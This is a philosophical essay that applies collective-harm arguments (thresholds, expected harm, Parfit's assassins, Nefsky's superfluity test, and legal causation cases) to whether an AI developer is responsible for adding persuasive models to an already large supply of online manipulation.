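Kagan's account excuses some contributors. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold, and a shopper who has reliable information that 66 other customers will each buy a chicken that day. The butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys one, so Kagan has no objection to her buying one, as long as her purchase doesn't encourage other people to eat more chicken.

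The order in which people buy doesn't matter here. With 67 customers, the 50th triggered the second crate, but if she had stayed at home, the next customer would have triggered it instead, so no single customer makes a difference. If there had been exactly 50 customers, each would have made a difference, because the second crate would not have been triggered without all of them.

The same goes for the ten developers with 10 units each when the step is at 50 units. The fifth to enter the market brought the total to the threshold, but if either the fifth or the tenth withdrew now, the total would still be 90 units and the harm would not fall.

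The threshold account excuses the developer if manipulation has only one threshold, the existing supply has clearly passed it, and further supply does no other harm. This could be true of a forum where fake accounts have already driven out all the genuine members.

But unlike Kagan's shopper, an AI developer usually doesn't know where the trigger lies or how much everyone else will contribute. It can't work out either from the fact that the internet is full of manipulation, just as a shopper couldn't from the fact that chicken is popular.

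Some people would reject the excuse even with perfect information. Parfit imagines that a single torturer turns up for work one morning and finds the victims already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button, knowing that nobody will notice. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to condemn the original torturers for what they do together.

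Spiekermann thinks the last torturer does nothing wrong if 999 others have already pressed their buttons. He compares the torturer to a man who pours a pint of water into a catastrophic flood. However, he distinguishes a process that is already fixed from one that still depends on other people's decisions. If others may yet refrain, one person's restraint could combine with theirs to spare the victim some pain.

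A rival's open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, whereas a rival that runs its model on its own servers can still add safeguards or switch it off. A developer may therefore be right to treat the supply of downloaded models as fixed, but it shouldn't assume that the hosted ones will stay the same.

### Several possible thresholds

Hedden notes that a collective harm can have more than one threshold. A developer that has shown supply is past one threshold may therefore be about to push it over another. Manipulation has at least three plausible thresholds, but the persuasion experiments don't show where any of them lies, because they measured changes in people's views and behaviour rather than how different levels of supply affect a whole society.

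#### A close vote

Elections have the clearest thresholds, and each has its own. Suppose a candidate would win by 3,000 votes without any manipulation, but campaigns using ten different developers' models each cut her lead by 350, so she loses by 500. If one developer had blocked the campaign using its model, she would still have lost by 150, but if two had, she would have won by 200. If her original lead had been 3,400, any one of the ten developers could have changed the result by blocking the campaign using its model.

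People can learn from opinion polls roughly how close a race is. Hedden thinks this makes voting different from buying chicken, where even experts can't say how near the next threshold is. A developer could cite polls to argue that its model won't decide a particular election. But a model may stay in use for a year or more, in many countries, and nobody has polls for an election that hasn't been called yet. The developer would need to show that every race its model might influence is too lopsided for the model to decide.

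Chappell (2021) argues in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* that a few votes can matter even if courts and recounts decide the closest elections. The argument is that a system that responds to large changes must respond to some small ones, because enough small changes make a large one. If courts step in whenever the margin is below 500 votes, for example, there is a new threshold at 500, where one vote determines whether they step in.

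#### Trust in genuine evidence

If people see enough convincing fakes, they may stop believing genuine videos and documents too. A politician caught on camera taking a bribe could then call the recording a fake.

This might happen suddenly for each person but gradually for society. Suppose a million people each stop trusting video evidence at some level of supply, and these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100 units. Each additional unit then causes 10,000 more people to lose their trust. A developer that adds 10 units causes 100,000 people to lose theirs, whether it enters the market early or late. Although each person has a threshold, the total harm rises in proportion to supply, so there is no single point after which everyone may stop worrying about further additions.

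If people's levels are bunched between 40 and 60 units instead, each unit in that range causes 50,000 people to lose their trust, and units outside it cause no loss. Institutions could produce even larger steps. If a television station decided fakes had become too common and stopped using footage from the public, all its viewers would lose that source of evidence on the same day.

Nefsky might say that there is no precise moment when a society loses its trust in evidence. That seems right, but Chappell's answer about the fish applies here too. If a few more people disbelieve a genuine recording, the situation has got worse.

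#### Defences that can't keep up

Platforms, banks and election officials can handle only a limited amount of manipulation at a time. Suppose a platform's moderators can review 10,000 suspicious accounts a day. They can keep up if 9,900 are reported each day, but if 10,100 are reported, they fall behind by 100 a day. After a year, 36,500 accounts are waiting for review and can keep operating until moderators reach them.

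In this example, a developer whose model adds 200 reports a day turns a working moderation system into one that is slowly failing. If the moderators were already falling behind, the same 200 reports would make the backlog grow faster. The harm therefore keeps growing after the defences have failed, and a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that they had failed already.

Overtime or automatic filters could absorb some extra reports. In discussing farming, Hedden argues that buffers in general move the thresholds further apart but don't remove them.

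### Whether supply could fall back below a threshold

A developer that relies on supply having already passed a threshold also has to assume that supply will stay above it. Whether other developers could bring supply back below the threshold depends on how large the excess is and how much of the withdrawn supply someone else would replace. The table uses the same ten developers with 10 units each and assumes that any replacement comes from outside the group, for example from open-weight models.

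| Threshold | Withdrawals needed without replacement | Withdrawals needed if others replace 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95 units | 1 | 3 |
| 75 units | 3 | More than ten |
| 50 units | 6 | More than ten |

With 80% replacement, supply would fall only to 80 units even if all ten developers withdrew. If the threshold is 50, they cannot prevent the harm, even together. Without replacement, six of them could end it by withdrawing, yet the threshold account would still excuse all ten as long as none expected the others to withdraw. Excusing them in that case is probably the account's greatest weakness as a moral theory.

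The excuse that a release makes no difference can also stop applying. If safeguards at other companies cut total supply from 100 units to 55, supply stays above the threshold of 50 only because of the developer's 10 units. The developer's release could then be responsible for all the harm, even if it made no difference before.

Some damage would remain even if the supply of manipulation fell. A manipulated election result usually stands, although the next election lets voters choose again. The moderators with a backlog of 36,500 accounts would need another year to clear it if reports fell back to 9,900 a day. Trust may take longest to recover, because people who have stopped believing videos may not notice that fakes have become rarer.

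A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model when supply falls toward a threshold. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this, so it would need good reason to believe that supply will stay above the threshold for as long as people use the model.

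## Expected-harm accounts: a small chance of making the difference

Many consequentialists think that a developer unsure where the thresholds are should consider the expected harm of its release, which is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. On this view, a small chance of causing a great harm can count as heavily against an act as the certainty of causing a modest one. Most of the debate about this idea uses the example of consumers buying chicken.

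### The odds of tipping the balance

The poultry industry won't react if one person becomes a vegetarian, but it would produce less if enough people did. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, supposes that it takes 10,000 new vegetarians to change anything, and that the industry then raises 100,000 fewer birds a year. He admits that he has no idea what the true figures are. On these numbers, one new vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds, which has an expected value of ten birds. Singer gives that chance the same weight as the certainty of sparing ten.

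Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, adds that a higher threshold doesn't weaken the argument, because the more people it takes to change production, the more birds the change will spare. He also points out that we already take tiny chances seriously. The emergency exits on a particular plane have far less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving anyone in a given week, yet people would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew the plane for a week with broken exits.

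Kagan supposes that every Tth purchase of a chicken triggers an order for another T chickens. Each purchase then has a 1 in T chance of making T chickens suffer, so the expected harm is 1/T × T, or one chicken's suffering, whether T is 25 or 25,000. A shopper can therefore know the expected harm of her purchase without knowing the probability that it does any harm. Kagan thinks she shouldn't buy the chicken if its suffering outweighs her enjoyment of eating it. He doesn't call the purchase wrong, however, because most such purchases harm no chickens and please the buyer.

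The expected harm of one purchase then equals the average harm of all purchases, but this depends on two assumptions. Each trigger must set off an order about as large as the number of purchases between triggers. The shopper must also have no information about how far sales are from a trigger, so that she has to treat every distance as equally likely. The shopper who knew that 66 others would buy a chicken had such information, so her expected harm was zero.

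### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know too much for the second assumption to hold. In his example, Richard makes paper T-shirts and sells them online. They cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he sells more than 18,000 this month, he will print 25,000 next month.

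A customer who knows all this is considering buying one shirt. His purchase will make a difference only if it brings the month's sales to exactly 18,001, in which case Richard will print an extra 5,000. For the expected effect to be one shirt, the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000. Budolfson says the chance is dramatically lower, which makes the expected effect "essentially zero".

To see how much lower, suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance of selling exactly 18,001 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying one is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. The bell curve is unreliable so far from the average, because a celebrity might wear one of the shirts and double Richard's sales. But the true chance could be thousands of times higher and still be negligible.

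Budolfson concludes that Singer, Norcross and Kagan make an invalid inference. They infer that if n people acting together would have some effect, and we don't know how many will act, then each person has a 1 in n chance of triggering it. This would work if we had no further evidence, but we usually have some. For example, shops and wholesalers routinely sell leftover meat for dog food, and this slack can absorb a small change in demand before it reaches a farm. Similarly, a power station won't burn less fuel because one household turns off its lights.

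Online platforms have slack too. Moderators who normally have time to spare will deal with one more fake account as easily as the rest.

Budolfson notices a strange consequence of his own argument. If slack makes it harmless to buy a chicken, farmers could make their product morally acceptable to consequentialists by raising and wasting even more chickens. Similarly, AI companies could flood the internet with so much manipulation that each further release does almost no harm.

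### Buffers and ignorance

The most detailed replies to Budolfson come from economics. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, agree that the expected effect needn't equal the average effect, but they deny that shoppers can infer much from slack about how close they are to a threshold. Some buffers are thresholds themselves. If an egg warehouse restocks only when it is nearly empty, fewer customers trigger an order, but each order is larger. Other waste stays the same whatever people buy. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, imagine a shop that always orders a thousand chickens more than it expects to sell. It wastes a lot of meat, but its orders rise and fall with its sales exactly as they would if it wasted none.

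McMullen and Halteman also explain how a small change in demand can affect farms even though most farmers ignore it. When the price drops slightly, most farmers absorb the loss, but those who were barely breaking even may give up. Scammers probably respond in a similar way. A slightly cheaper or more persuasive model would make little difference to a profitable fraud, but it could keep a struggling one in business.

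Hedden focuses on what the T-shirt buyer knows. Budolfson tells us Richard's trigger and his sales figures, but nobody knows the world chicken market that exactly. Hedden isn't surprised that detailed knowledge usually lowers the expected effect, because most purchases trigger nothing, and most people who learned all the facts would learn that their own purchase is harmless. The few at a threshold would learn that theirs is not, and their expected effect would rise. Hedden adds that the expected effect can be far below average and still matter. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, as he finds plausible, a purchase that adds 0.01 chickens in expectation is already too harmful.

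Isaacs and colleagues use economists' estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effects of the million purchases must add up to that total, so they average about 0.76 chickens per purchase. Unless a shopper has some reason to think her purchase is unusual, its expected effect should be close to that average.

Their second argument allows for large buffers. Production might respond to consumption in big, irregular jumps, but a shopper doesn't know how close consumption is to triggering the next one, so the expected effect of her purchase is an average over many possible levels of consumption. Suppose she is 95% confident that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year, a narrow range that still spans 40 million chickens. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that her purchase then adds at least 0.68 chickens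 in expectation.

Budolfson's point that signals get lost in a long supply chain doesn't change this. If only one signal in a hundred got through, a million purchases would also have only a hundredth of their expected effect, and the economists estimate that the effect is much larger than that.

The defenders of expected harm seem to have the stronger argument about chicken, but it relies on a kind of evidence that nobody has for manipulation. Isaacs and colleagues infer the effect of a small change in consumption from the measured effect of a large one. No one has measured how a large change in the supply of manipulation affects a society, and a developer who believes in saturation would predict little effect.

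Hedden himself thinks that expected harm can't settle every case. In one example, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One more flip can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so the expected harm of each person's flip is zero.

His other exception, which is closer to real life, is that two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equally good either. Each new persuasive model might make public debate a little better informed and a little less honest, and so leave it neither better nor worse, even though twenty models together make it clearly worse. In that case no single model crosses a threshold. Hedden argues that a plausible theory of how to choose between such outcomes would still let consequentialists condemn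 most of the contributions people intuitively think are wrong.

### When others are certain to cause the harm

Chappell, who defends expected-harm reasoning, thinks it would be pointless for one person to hold back if everyone else is determined to cause a harm and will certainly succeed regardless. In his view, the blame belongs to the others, and a moral theory with this implication is not mistaken. He considers a theory flawed only if people who all followed it correctly would together cause a harm they all want to avoid.

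Chappell uses this to answer Budolfson. He compares the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffers with the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If too few are willing, they can't prevent the harm even together, so it is no objection to the theory that it excuses each of them. If enough are willing, he sees no reason for any of them to be so confident that the buffers will hold.

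The second half of this answer is less convincing for a small industry. In the earlier case, six of the ten developers would have to withdraw to end the harm. Suppose seven would withdraw if morality required it. Each can reasonably be confident that withdrawing alone would achieve nothing. All seven may therefore carry on, each correctly calculating that its own expected harm is close to zero, even though together they could end the harm. Expected-harm reasoning gives them a reason to negotiate, for instance by each promising to withdraw if five others do, but it gives none of them a reason to withdraw first.

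Chappell's excuse also requires near-certainty. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, he criticises "rounding to zero", which means treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all. A developer that is 95% sure others would cause the same harm has good reason to discount most of it, but not the remaining 5%.

Replacement by a rival is a different problem. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses George, a chemist in a story by Bernard Williams who, like Glover's scientist, would certainly be replaced if he turned down a weapons job. Whoever takes the job triggers the harm, so George's act isn't too small to matter, but its expected effect is still zero, and appealing to unknown thresholds can't change that. Venkatesh thinks such cases are common in market economies, where competitors quickly take the business a scrupulous company turns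 down.

If George is not certain that another chemist would accept the job, taking it has some expected harm. Venkatesh notes that the chance that the other chemist would pursue even more dangerous research could cancel this out.

A developer in George's position can go wrong by using only its best guess of the replacement rate. On the earlier curve with a step at 95 units, withholding the model prevents nothing if rivals are certain to replace 80% of the developer's contribution. But suppose there is an 80% chance that rivals would replace all of it and a 20% chance that they would replace none. The average replacement rate is still 80%, yet withholding the model has a 20% chance of preventing all 90.9 units of harm, an expected 18.2 units. The developer therefore has to calculate the harm under each possible response by its rivals and average the results, weighted by probability.

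Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that people who care about fairness or virtue, like consequentialists, should treat the strength of a reason to contribute as proportional to the expected benefit. They borrow a case from Nefsky in which three strangers find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One stranger has a $5 note, another has a $10 note and the third has only a quarter. The notes buy three bars with or without the quarter, so the third stranger has little reason to put it in, even if doing so might look generous.

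The case changes if she doesn't know how much is already in the machine. There are sixteen quarters in $4, so if every amount is equally likely, her quarter has a 1 in 16 chance of being the one that buys another bar. A 1 in 16 chance of a $4 bar is worth 25 cents, the same amount she would be giving up.

### Uncertainty about the response curve

This reasoning answers a developer who says that supply is probably nowhere near a threshold. It is less effective against one who says that the response curve, the relation between supply and harm, has flattened. Uncertainty about total supply smooths out steps in the curve, but the expected harm stays small where the curve is nearly flat. On the flattening curve used earlier, the tenth developer adds 0.91 units of harm. If it knows only that total supply is between 80 and 120 units, the harm it should expect to add is 0.94 units.

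Uncertainty about which curve is the right one matters much more. Suppose a developer knows that ten companies supply 10 units each and that the total harm is 90.9, but not how the harm depends on supply. It considers three possibilities:

- On the flattening curve, its own 10 units add 0.9.
- On the straight line, they add a tenth of the total, or 9.1.
- On the stepped curve, all the harm arrives at a single level of supply, which could equally well be anywhere between 0 and 100. Withdrawing 10 units prevents the harm only if that level is above 90. This has a 10% chance of being true, and 10% of 90.9 is again 9.1.

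The developer can then weight each result by how likely it thinks its curve is. The last column assumes that rivals would replace 80% of what the developer withheld.

| What the developer believes | Flattening | Straight | Stepped | Expected marginal harm | With 80% replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is certainly saturated | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Harm is probably saturated | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
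| All three are equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Harm is certainly not saturated | 0% | 50% | 50% | 9.1 | 1.8 |

A developer that is 80% sure of saturation should expect to do 2.5 units of harm, almost three times as much as if it were certain. More than half of that expected harm comes from the straight line, to which the developer gives a probability of only 15%. If the model had 2 units of benefit that nobody else would provide, and nobody would replace the model if it were withheld, releasing it would be worthwhile for a developer certain of saturation but not for one that is 80% sure.

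Evidence can bring the figure back down. If the developer learned that supply had passed the only step long ago, the stepped curve would contribute nothing, and the figure would fall from 2.5 to 2.1. Strong evidence of saturation would bring it close to 0.9. A developer adding to a harm that is already saturated would therefore benefit from good research into whether it is.

These calculations take the total harm as given, but it is also uncertain. For political opinions, the evidence is more consistent with manipulation mostly failing than with its harm having saturated. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that all ten models together do only 5 units of harm, with each adding 0.5. If it otherwise keeps the beliefs in the second row, its expected harm is about 1.5. That is less than the 2.5 in that row, but still more than if the developer were certain that the harm was large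 and saturated.

The percentages are invented, and a developer could reasonably choose different ones for different harms. Assigning 80% to saturation would be hard to justify for fraud, but perhaps easier for trust in online video.

### One of a few large contributors

Budolfson's objection is much weaker for leading AI developers because there are perhaps ten of them, compared with millions of shoppers. Suppose a company wants 3,000 of Richard's T-shirts. His other customers will buy between 14,000 and 16,000, so the company's order will bring the total to between 17,000 and 19,000. If every number in that range is equally likely, the order has about a 50% chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts. Its expected effect is 2,500 shirts, or 0.83 for each one the company buys, even though buying a single shirt in the same market has practically no expected effect.

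Something similar may be true of the defences against manipulation. Hedden concedes that expected harm could be far below average if somebody sets up a system to keep demand well away from the thresholds. He doubts this happens in the chicken market, because none of its many independent producers controls the total. But platforms and banks try to keep more moderators and fraud investigators than they normally need, so a small scam operation can be fairly confident that it won't overwhelm them. But if thousands of operations start using a popular new model in the same month, they could exhaust the spare capacity.

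The size of a contribution also affects how much sooner a threshold is reached. Norcross points out that a new vegetarian helps even if she isn't the one who reaches the next threshold, because the industry will reach it sooner. For one person, the difference in timing may be tiny. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports an argument by Budolfson that if a car trip takes the world's emissions past a threshold, they would have passed it an imperceptible moment later anyway. A developer's release can make a much larger difference. If the supply of manipulation is growing by 20 units a year, a release that adds 10 units brings every future threshold forward by six months, unless rivals would have filled the gap. If passing a threshold adds 90 units of harm a year, passing it six months early adds 45 units.

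Nefsky thinks that expected-harm accounts of individual emissions face a dilemma. If the chance that one drive makes a difference is so small that almost any pleasure outweighs the expected harm, then even Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays just for fun, does nothing wrong. If the expected harm is large enough to condemn her Sunday drives, then it also condemns Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to go hiking, when her trip produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Ms. Lavish's. Nefsky finds both verdicts implausible.

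The first problem hardly arises for a developer with a tenth of the market, whose chance of making a difference isn't tiny. The second problem does arise, because a careful company's only release this year would count as heavily as one of a reckless rival's many releases if both had the same expected harms and benefits. But this seems easier to accept for companies than for drivers. It would be oppressive to make drivers justify every trip to the woods, whereas a company releases only a few major models a year and can assess the expected harm of each.

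## Contributing to a harm without changing the outcome

If a developer is certain that others would cause the same harm, it adds no expected harm, and Chappell, for one, would excuse the developer. Other philosophers think people can act wrongly by taking part in a harm even if the outcome would have been the same without them.

### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit uses this case to show what goes wrong if we judge each act only by its own effects. We usually measure how much an act harms someone by comparing how he fares with how he would have fared without it. If either assassin had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the man, so by this measure neither assassin harmed him. If killing is wrong only because of the harm it does, then neither assassin did anything wrong.

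Each assassin can truthfully say, as the developer does, that the harm would have happened anyway. If the developer's fourth premise held without exception, neither assassin would be to blame.

Parfit finds this absurd, but he keeps the comparison because it gives the right advice in other cases. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. Someone else will certainly save the life if you don't, but nobody else can save the arm. Saving the life would be the greater benefit in the ordinary sense, yet you should obviously save the arm. A benefit that others would provide anyway shouldn't count in your decision, so it would be odd if a harm that others would cause anyway always counted.

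### Who belongs to the set

Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If neither assassin had fired, the victim would have lived, so together they harmed him, and each acted wrongly by doing his part.

The principle needs a rule for who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if the two assassins and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, even though Astaire had nothing to do with the killing. So Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This excludes Astaire, because the victim would have lived if the two assassins alone had acted differently.

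This rule handles some difficult cases well. A poisoner tricks a man into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes, but a gunman kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would still have died if just one of them had acted differently, but he would have lived if both had, so both acted wrongly. In a second case, there is no gunman, but a bystander saves someone else's life in the only way he can, which instantly kills the dying man. The bystander would not have done this to a healthy man, so the poisoner alone could have prevented the death. The poisoner is therefore the whole "group", and Parfit thinks the bystander did the right thing.

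A developer might compare itself to the bystander and say that it releases a useful model only because manipulation is already as bad as it can get. A developer can honestly say this only if it would have held its model back had there been no others. The companies that released the earliest persuasive models can't use this defence.

The rule fails when more people contribute than the outcome needs. Parfit imagines a hundred miners in a flooding shaft and a lift that rises if four people stand on a platform. Five people stand on it, and the miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away. Ten different pairs therefore count as the smallest group, and there is no reason to choose one over another. The same problem arises with the ten developers from the earlier examples. If the harm occurs at 50 units, six of them would have to withdraw to prevent it, and there are 210 ways to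 choose six. Each developer belongs to 126 of these groups and is missing from the other 84.

Parfit also held that there is no reason to join a group that is already large enough. He imagines a cart that will carry water to a thousand wounded men in a desert. A thousand people have each poured in a pint and the cart is full, so another pint would only spill. But if the same is true of harmful groups, a developer that knows there is already more than enough manipulation has no reason to stay out, and an assassin who knows that another is about to fire has no reason not to shoot. According to Nefsky, Parfit later admitted that his rules for membership excluded the acts he had wanted to condemn.

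Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses a simpler rule from the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren, by which everyone who adds to the quantity that causes the harm is a member of the group, whatever they intend. Any developer whose model adds to the supply of manipulation is therefore a member. However, the rule doesn't explain why membership matters. In the vending-machine case, a stranger who added her quarter to the banknotes would count as one of the people who fed the hikers, but she has little reason to add it, since it buys nothing.

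### What each assassin intended

Parfit had given up the principle by 1988. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) concludes that the assassins acted wrongly together but that neither acted wrongly individually, if "wrongly" refers to what they ought to have done given all the facts. He saw no contradiction, since people who are each weak can be strong together.

Blame is a separate question. Parfit thought it depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe, not on what his bullet did. If neither assassin knew about the other, both attempted murder, and each deserves as much blame as a lone murderer. Similarly, even if ten developers each paid a tenth of the compensation for the damage they cause, each could deserve more than a tenth of the blame.

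If each assassin knew that the other would fire, Parfit thinks we have to ask why they fired. If they had agreed to fire, each made the other more likely to shoot by agreeing, and that was wrong because of its effects. If they hadn't agreed, each should still have held his fire if there was the slightest chance that the other would too, because holding fire could not have made things worse and might have saved the man.

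That last argument is weaker for developers. A company that is alone in withholding a useful model gives up the model's benefits, and as Parfit points out, even a small loss changes the case, because someone who holds back alone then makes the outcome slightly worse. The company has to weigh that loss against the chance that enough others will hold back too. The point about collusion is more relevant to developers, because companies that keep announcing that everyone will release such models anyway may make that more likely.

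### Two fires that merge

Courts have dealt with the assassins' defence for more than a century, often in cases about fires. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that joined another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done all the damage by itself. But the law has long allowed courts to hold each person liable when several people simultaneously cause one harm, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) explains.

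Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, when several fires merge and each alone would have caused the same damage, nobody who started one counts as having caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes an alternative test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

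To apply this test to the railway, we can leave out the other fire and list the remaining conditions: the railway's fire, something dry for it to burn, and a building in its path. Together these were enough to destroy the building, but without the railway's fire the others would not have been. The railway's fire was therefore a cause, even though the building would have burned without it. By the same reasoning, the other fire was also a cause, and each assassin's bullet was a cause of the victim's death.

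The test also works when no single contribution is sufficient. Suppose ten developers each contribute 10 units and the harm occurs at 50. One developer's 10 units and the 40 from any four others are enough to cause it, but the 40 alone are not. Each of the ten is therefore a cause, and there is no need to single out one group. A New York court reached a similar conclusion in 1904, in Warren v. Parkhurst, about 26 mill owners who had each let a trivial amount of sewage into a creek. The court held that the owners had together caused the stench that ruined a property downstream, although none of them had caused it alone.

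The railway's fire would not have been a cause, however, if the other fire had already burned the building down. Similarly, fake accounts that join a forum after the genuine members have left can't have driven them away. But if several campaigns spread the same false report before an election, and any one of them would have kept a certain voter at home, their messages combine to cause the harm, as the fires did in Minnesota. A developer can't claim that its model came too late to cause a harm just because the model was the last to enter the market. The harm must have been complete before anyone used the model.

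If a scammer uses one company's model to talk a pensioner out of her savings, then of all the models he could have used, only that one played a part in what happened to her. So the developer can't deny that its model was a cause merely because the scammer had alternatives.

Being a cause isn't the same as doing wrong. By this test, the oxygen in the air was also a cause of the fires, and the company that supplies a developer's electricity is a cause of whatever people do with the developer's model. Courts also disagree about whether minor contributions count as causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One example is a lesser wound given to a man who bleeds to death after another attacker stabs him fatally.

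Courts are more lenient about failures to act. Suppose two people must both turn their keys to close a floodgate, and neither turns up. Each absence was enough to let the flood through, just as each bullet was enough to kill, but most courts would hold neither keyholder liable. A developer without safeguards might compare itself to a keyholder, arguing that a determined campaign gets through unless every company blocks it, so one more company's failure to block it changes nothing. The comparison is hard to accept from a company that runs its own model, because the company both fails to stop the campaign and uses its own servers to do the work that the people running it ask for.

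### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky agrees that an act can be part of a cause without making a difference, but she asks when this gives someone a reason to do or avoid the act. In her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, she traces the puzzle to what she thinks is a false assumption, that an act can help to bring something about only if it makes a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a woman who sees her vote for Hillary Clinton as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If someone objects that one vote won't decide the election, the woman may fall back on other reasons for voting, such as her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks the woman's original view was at least partly right.

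Nefsky's main example is a larger version of the water cart. Ten thousand people at the edge of a desert have a pint of water each, and ten thousand thirsty people in the desert will share whatever goes into the cart. One pint gives each of them an extra drop, too little to feel. Fanciullo sets out Nefsky's conditions for when a pint could help in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. When you add your pint, it must be possible that the thirsty people will get relief, and also possible that they won't, at least partly because too few people have added water. While both are possible, your pint is not superfluous.

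If the outcome is already certain, a contribution can be part of the cause and still be superfluous. In Nefsky's example, a driver has paid for parking until six o'clock, after which parking is free, but she puts in more money. The police see that the meter shows a time after six and don't give her a ticket. The extra money is part of why they don't, but she was never in danger of getting a ticket for paying too little.

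*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives an example closer to replacement. The passengers on a sinking ship scoop out water with buckets. If they are too slow, infallible pumps will start just in time. The passengers may well be the ones who save the ship. But because of the pumps, the ship was never going to sink, and no single bucketful helps in Nefsky's sense.

#### Fanciullo's machines

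Fanciullo doubts that these conditions identify a real reason to contribute. Suppose the other water comes from a machine instead of other people, and the machine will release either 9,999 pints or none. The thirsty people may get relief, or they may go without it because there is too little water, so Nefsky's conditions seem to give you a reason to add your pint. But adding it is pointless, because nobody will notice your pint if the machine releases its water, and your pint alone will relieve nobody if it doesn't.

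Nefsky could answer that her conditions refer to a lack of acts, and that machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to release a pint as a person would be. If only acts count, you have no reason to add your pint, even when everyone else on earth is dying of thirst, because the other pints would come from machines. He also imagines people who have no intention of giving their water away but are standing on a floor so slippery that they will probably spill it into the cart. Spilling water is an act, so you would have a reason to add your pint. Fanciullo finds this difference implausible. He suspects that if we have any reason to contribute in such cases, it depends on whether the others are willing to contribute.

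The single machine is his best example, because it shows that an outcome can depend on the total amount of water without depending on contributions like yours. The 9,999 machines are less of a problem for Nefsky, who could replace the requirement that the other contributions be acts with a requirement that the total consist of many separate contributions of a similar size. You would then have a reason to add your pint to the water from the 9,999 machines, but not to the water from the single machine. This change would also give sensible results for manipulation. A small developer's release would be superfluous if one government agency produced nearly all the manipulation, because the outcome would depend on the agency, but a release by one of ten similar companies would not be superfluous.

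Asker raises a different objection, arguing that Nefsky's account fails by the standard Nefsky applies to expected-harm accounts. Nefsky criticises those accounts because the reasons they provide can be so weak that a minor inconvenience outweighs them. A developer that applies Nefsky's conditions can find out whether its release might help to cause a harm, but not how much weight to give that against the model's benefits or a year's revenue.

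### Whether a release into a saturated supply is superfluous

Under Nefsky's test, a release is superfluous if the harm is certain to happen whatever the developers do, but not if the harm might still be avoided, or be much less severe, because enough of them held back. Asker explains that a reduction in severity counts if it is large enough to matter morally.

Saturation alone therefore doesn't make a release superfluous. On the flattening curve, one developer's withdrawal barely reduces the harm, but if five of the ten withdrew, the harm would fall from 90.9 units to 83.3. As long as that larger reduction is a real possibility, each developer can help bring it about by withholding its model.

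| Situation | Is the release a necessary element of a sufficient set? | Is it superfluous by Nefsky's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts had emptied a forum before the model came out | No | Yes |
| Ten developers supply 100 units, harm arrives at 50, and six of them might withdraw | Yes | No |
| The same ten developers, but others would replace 80% of whatever they withheld | Yes | Yes |
| A campaign would certainly switch to an equally good model | Yes | Yes |
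| The curve has flattened, but half of the developers might stop | Yes | No |

With 80% replacement, supply stays at 50 or above even if all ten developers hold back. A campaign that is certain to find an equally good model elsewhere is like the ship with the pumps. In both cases, the developer helps cause a harm that its restraint could not have helped prevent.

It is less clear what should count as possible. If any conceivable chance is enough, hardly any release is superfluous, because governments might ban persuasive models tomorrow. If the chance must be serious, a developer has to estimate how likely its rivals are to hold back, much as it would when calculating expected harm.

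Even so, the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier case, seven developers are willing to withdraw, and six withdrawals would end the harm. Expected-harm reasoning gives none of them a reason to withdraw first. By Nefsky's test, each has a reason to withdraw, because six withdrawals are possible and its own could be one of them. If all seven act on that reason, the harm ends. This is an advantage of Nefsky's test over the threshold and expected-harm accounts, at least in an industry small enough for companies to know what the others are likely to do.

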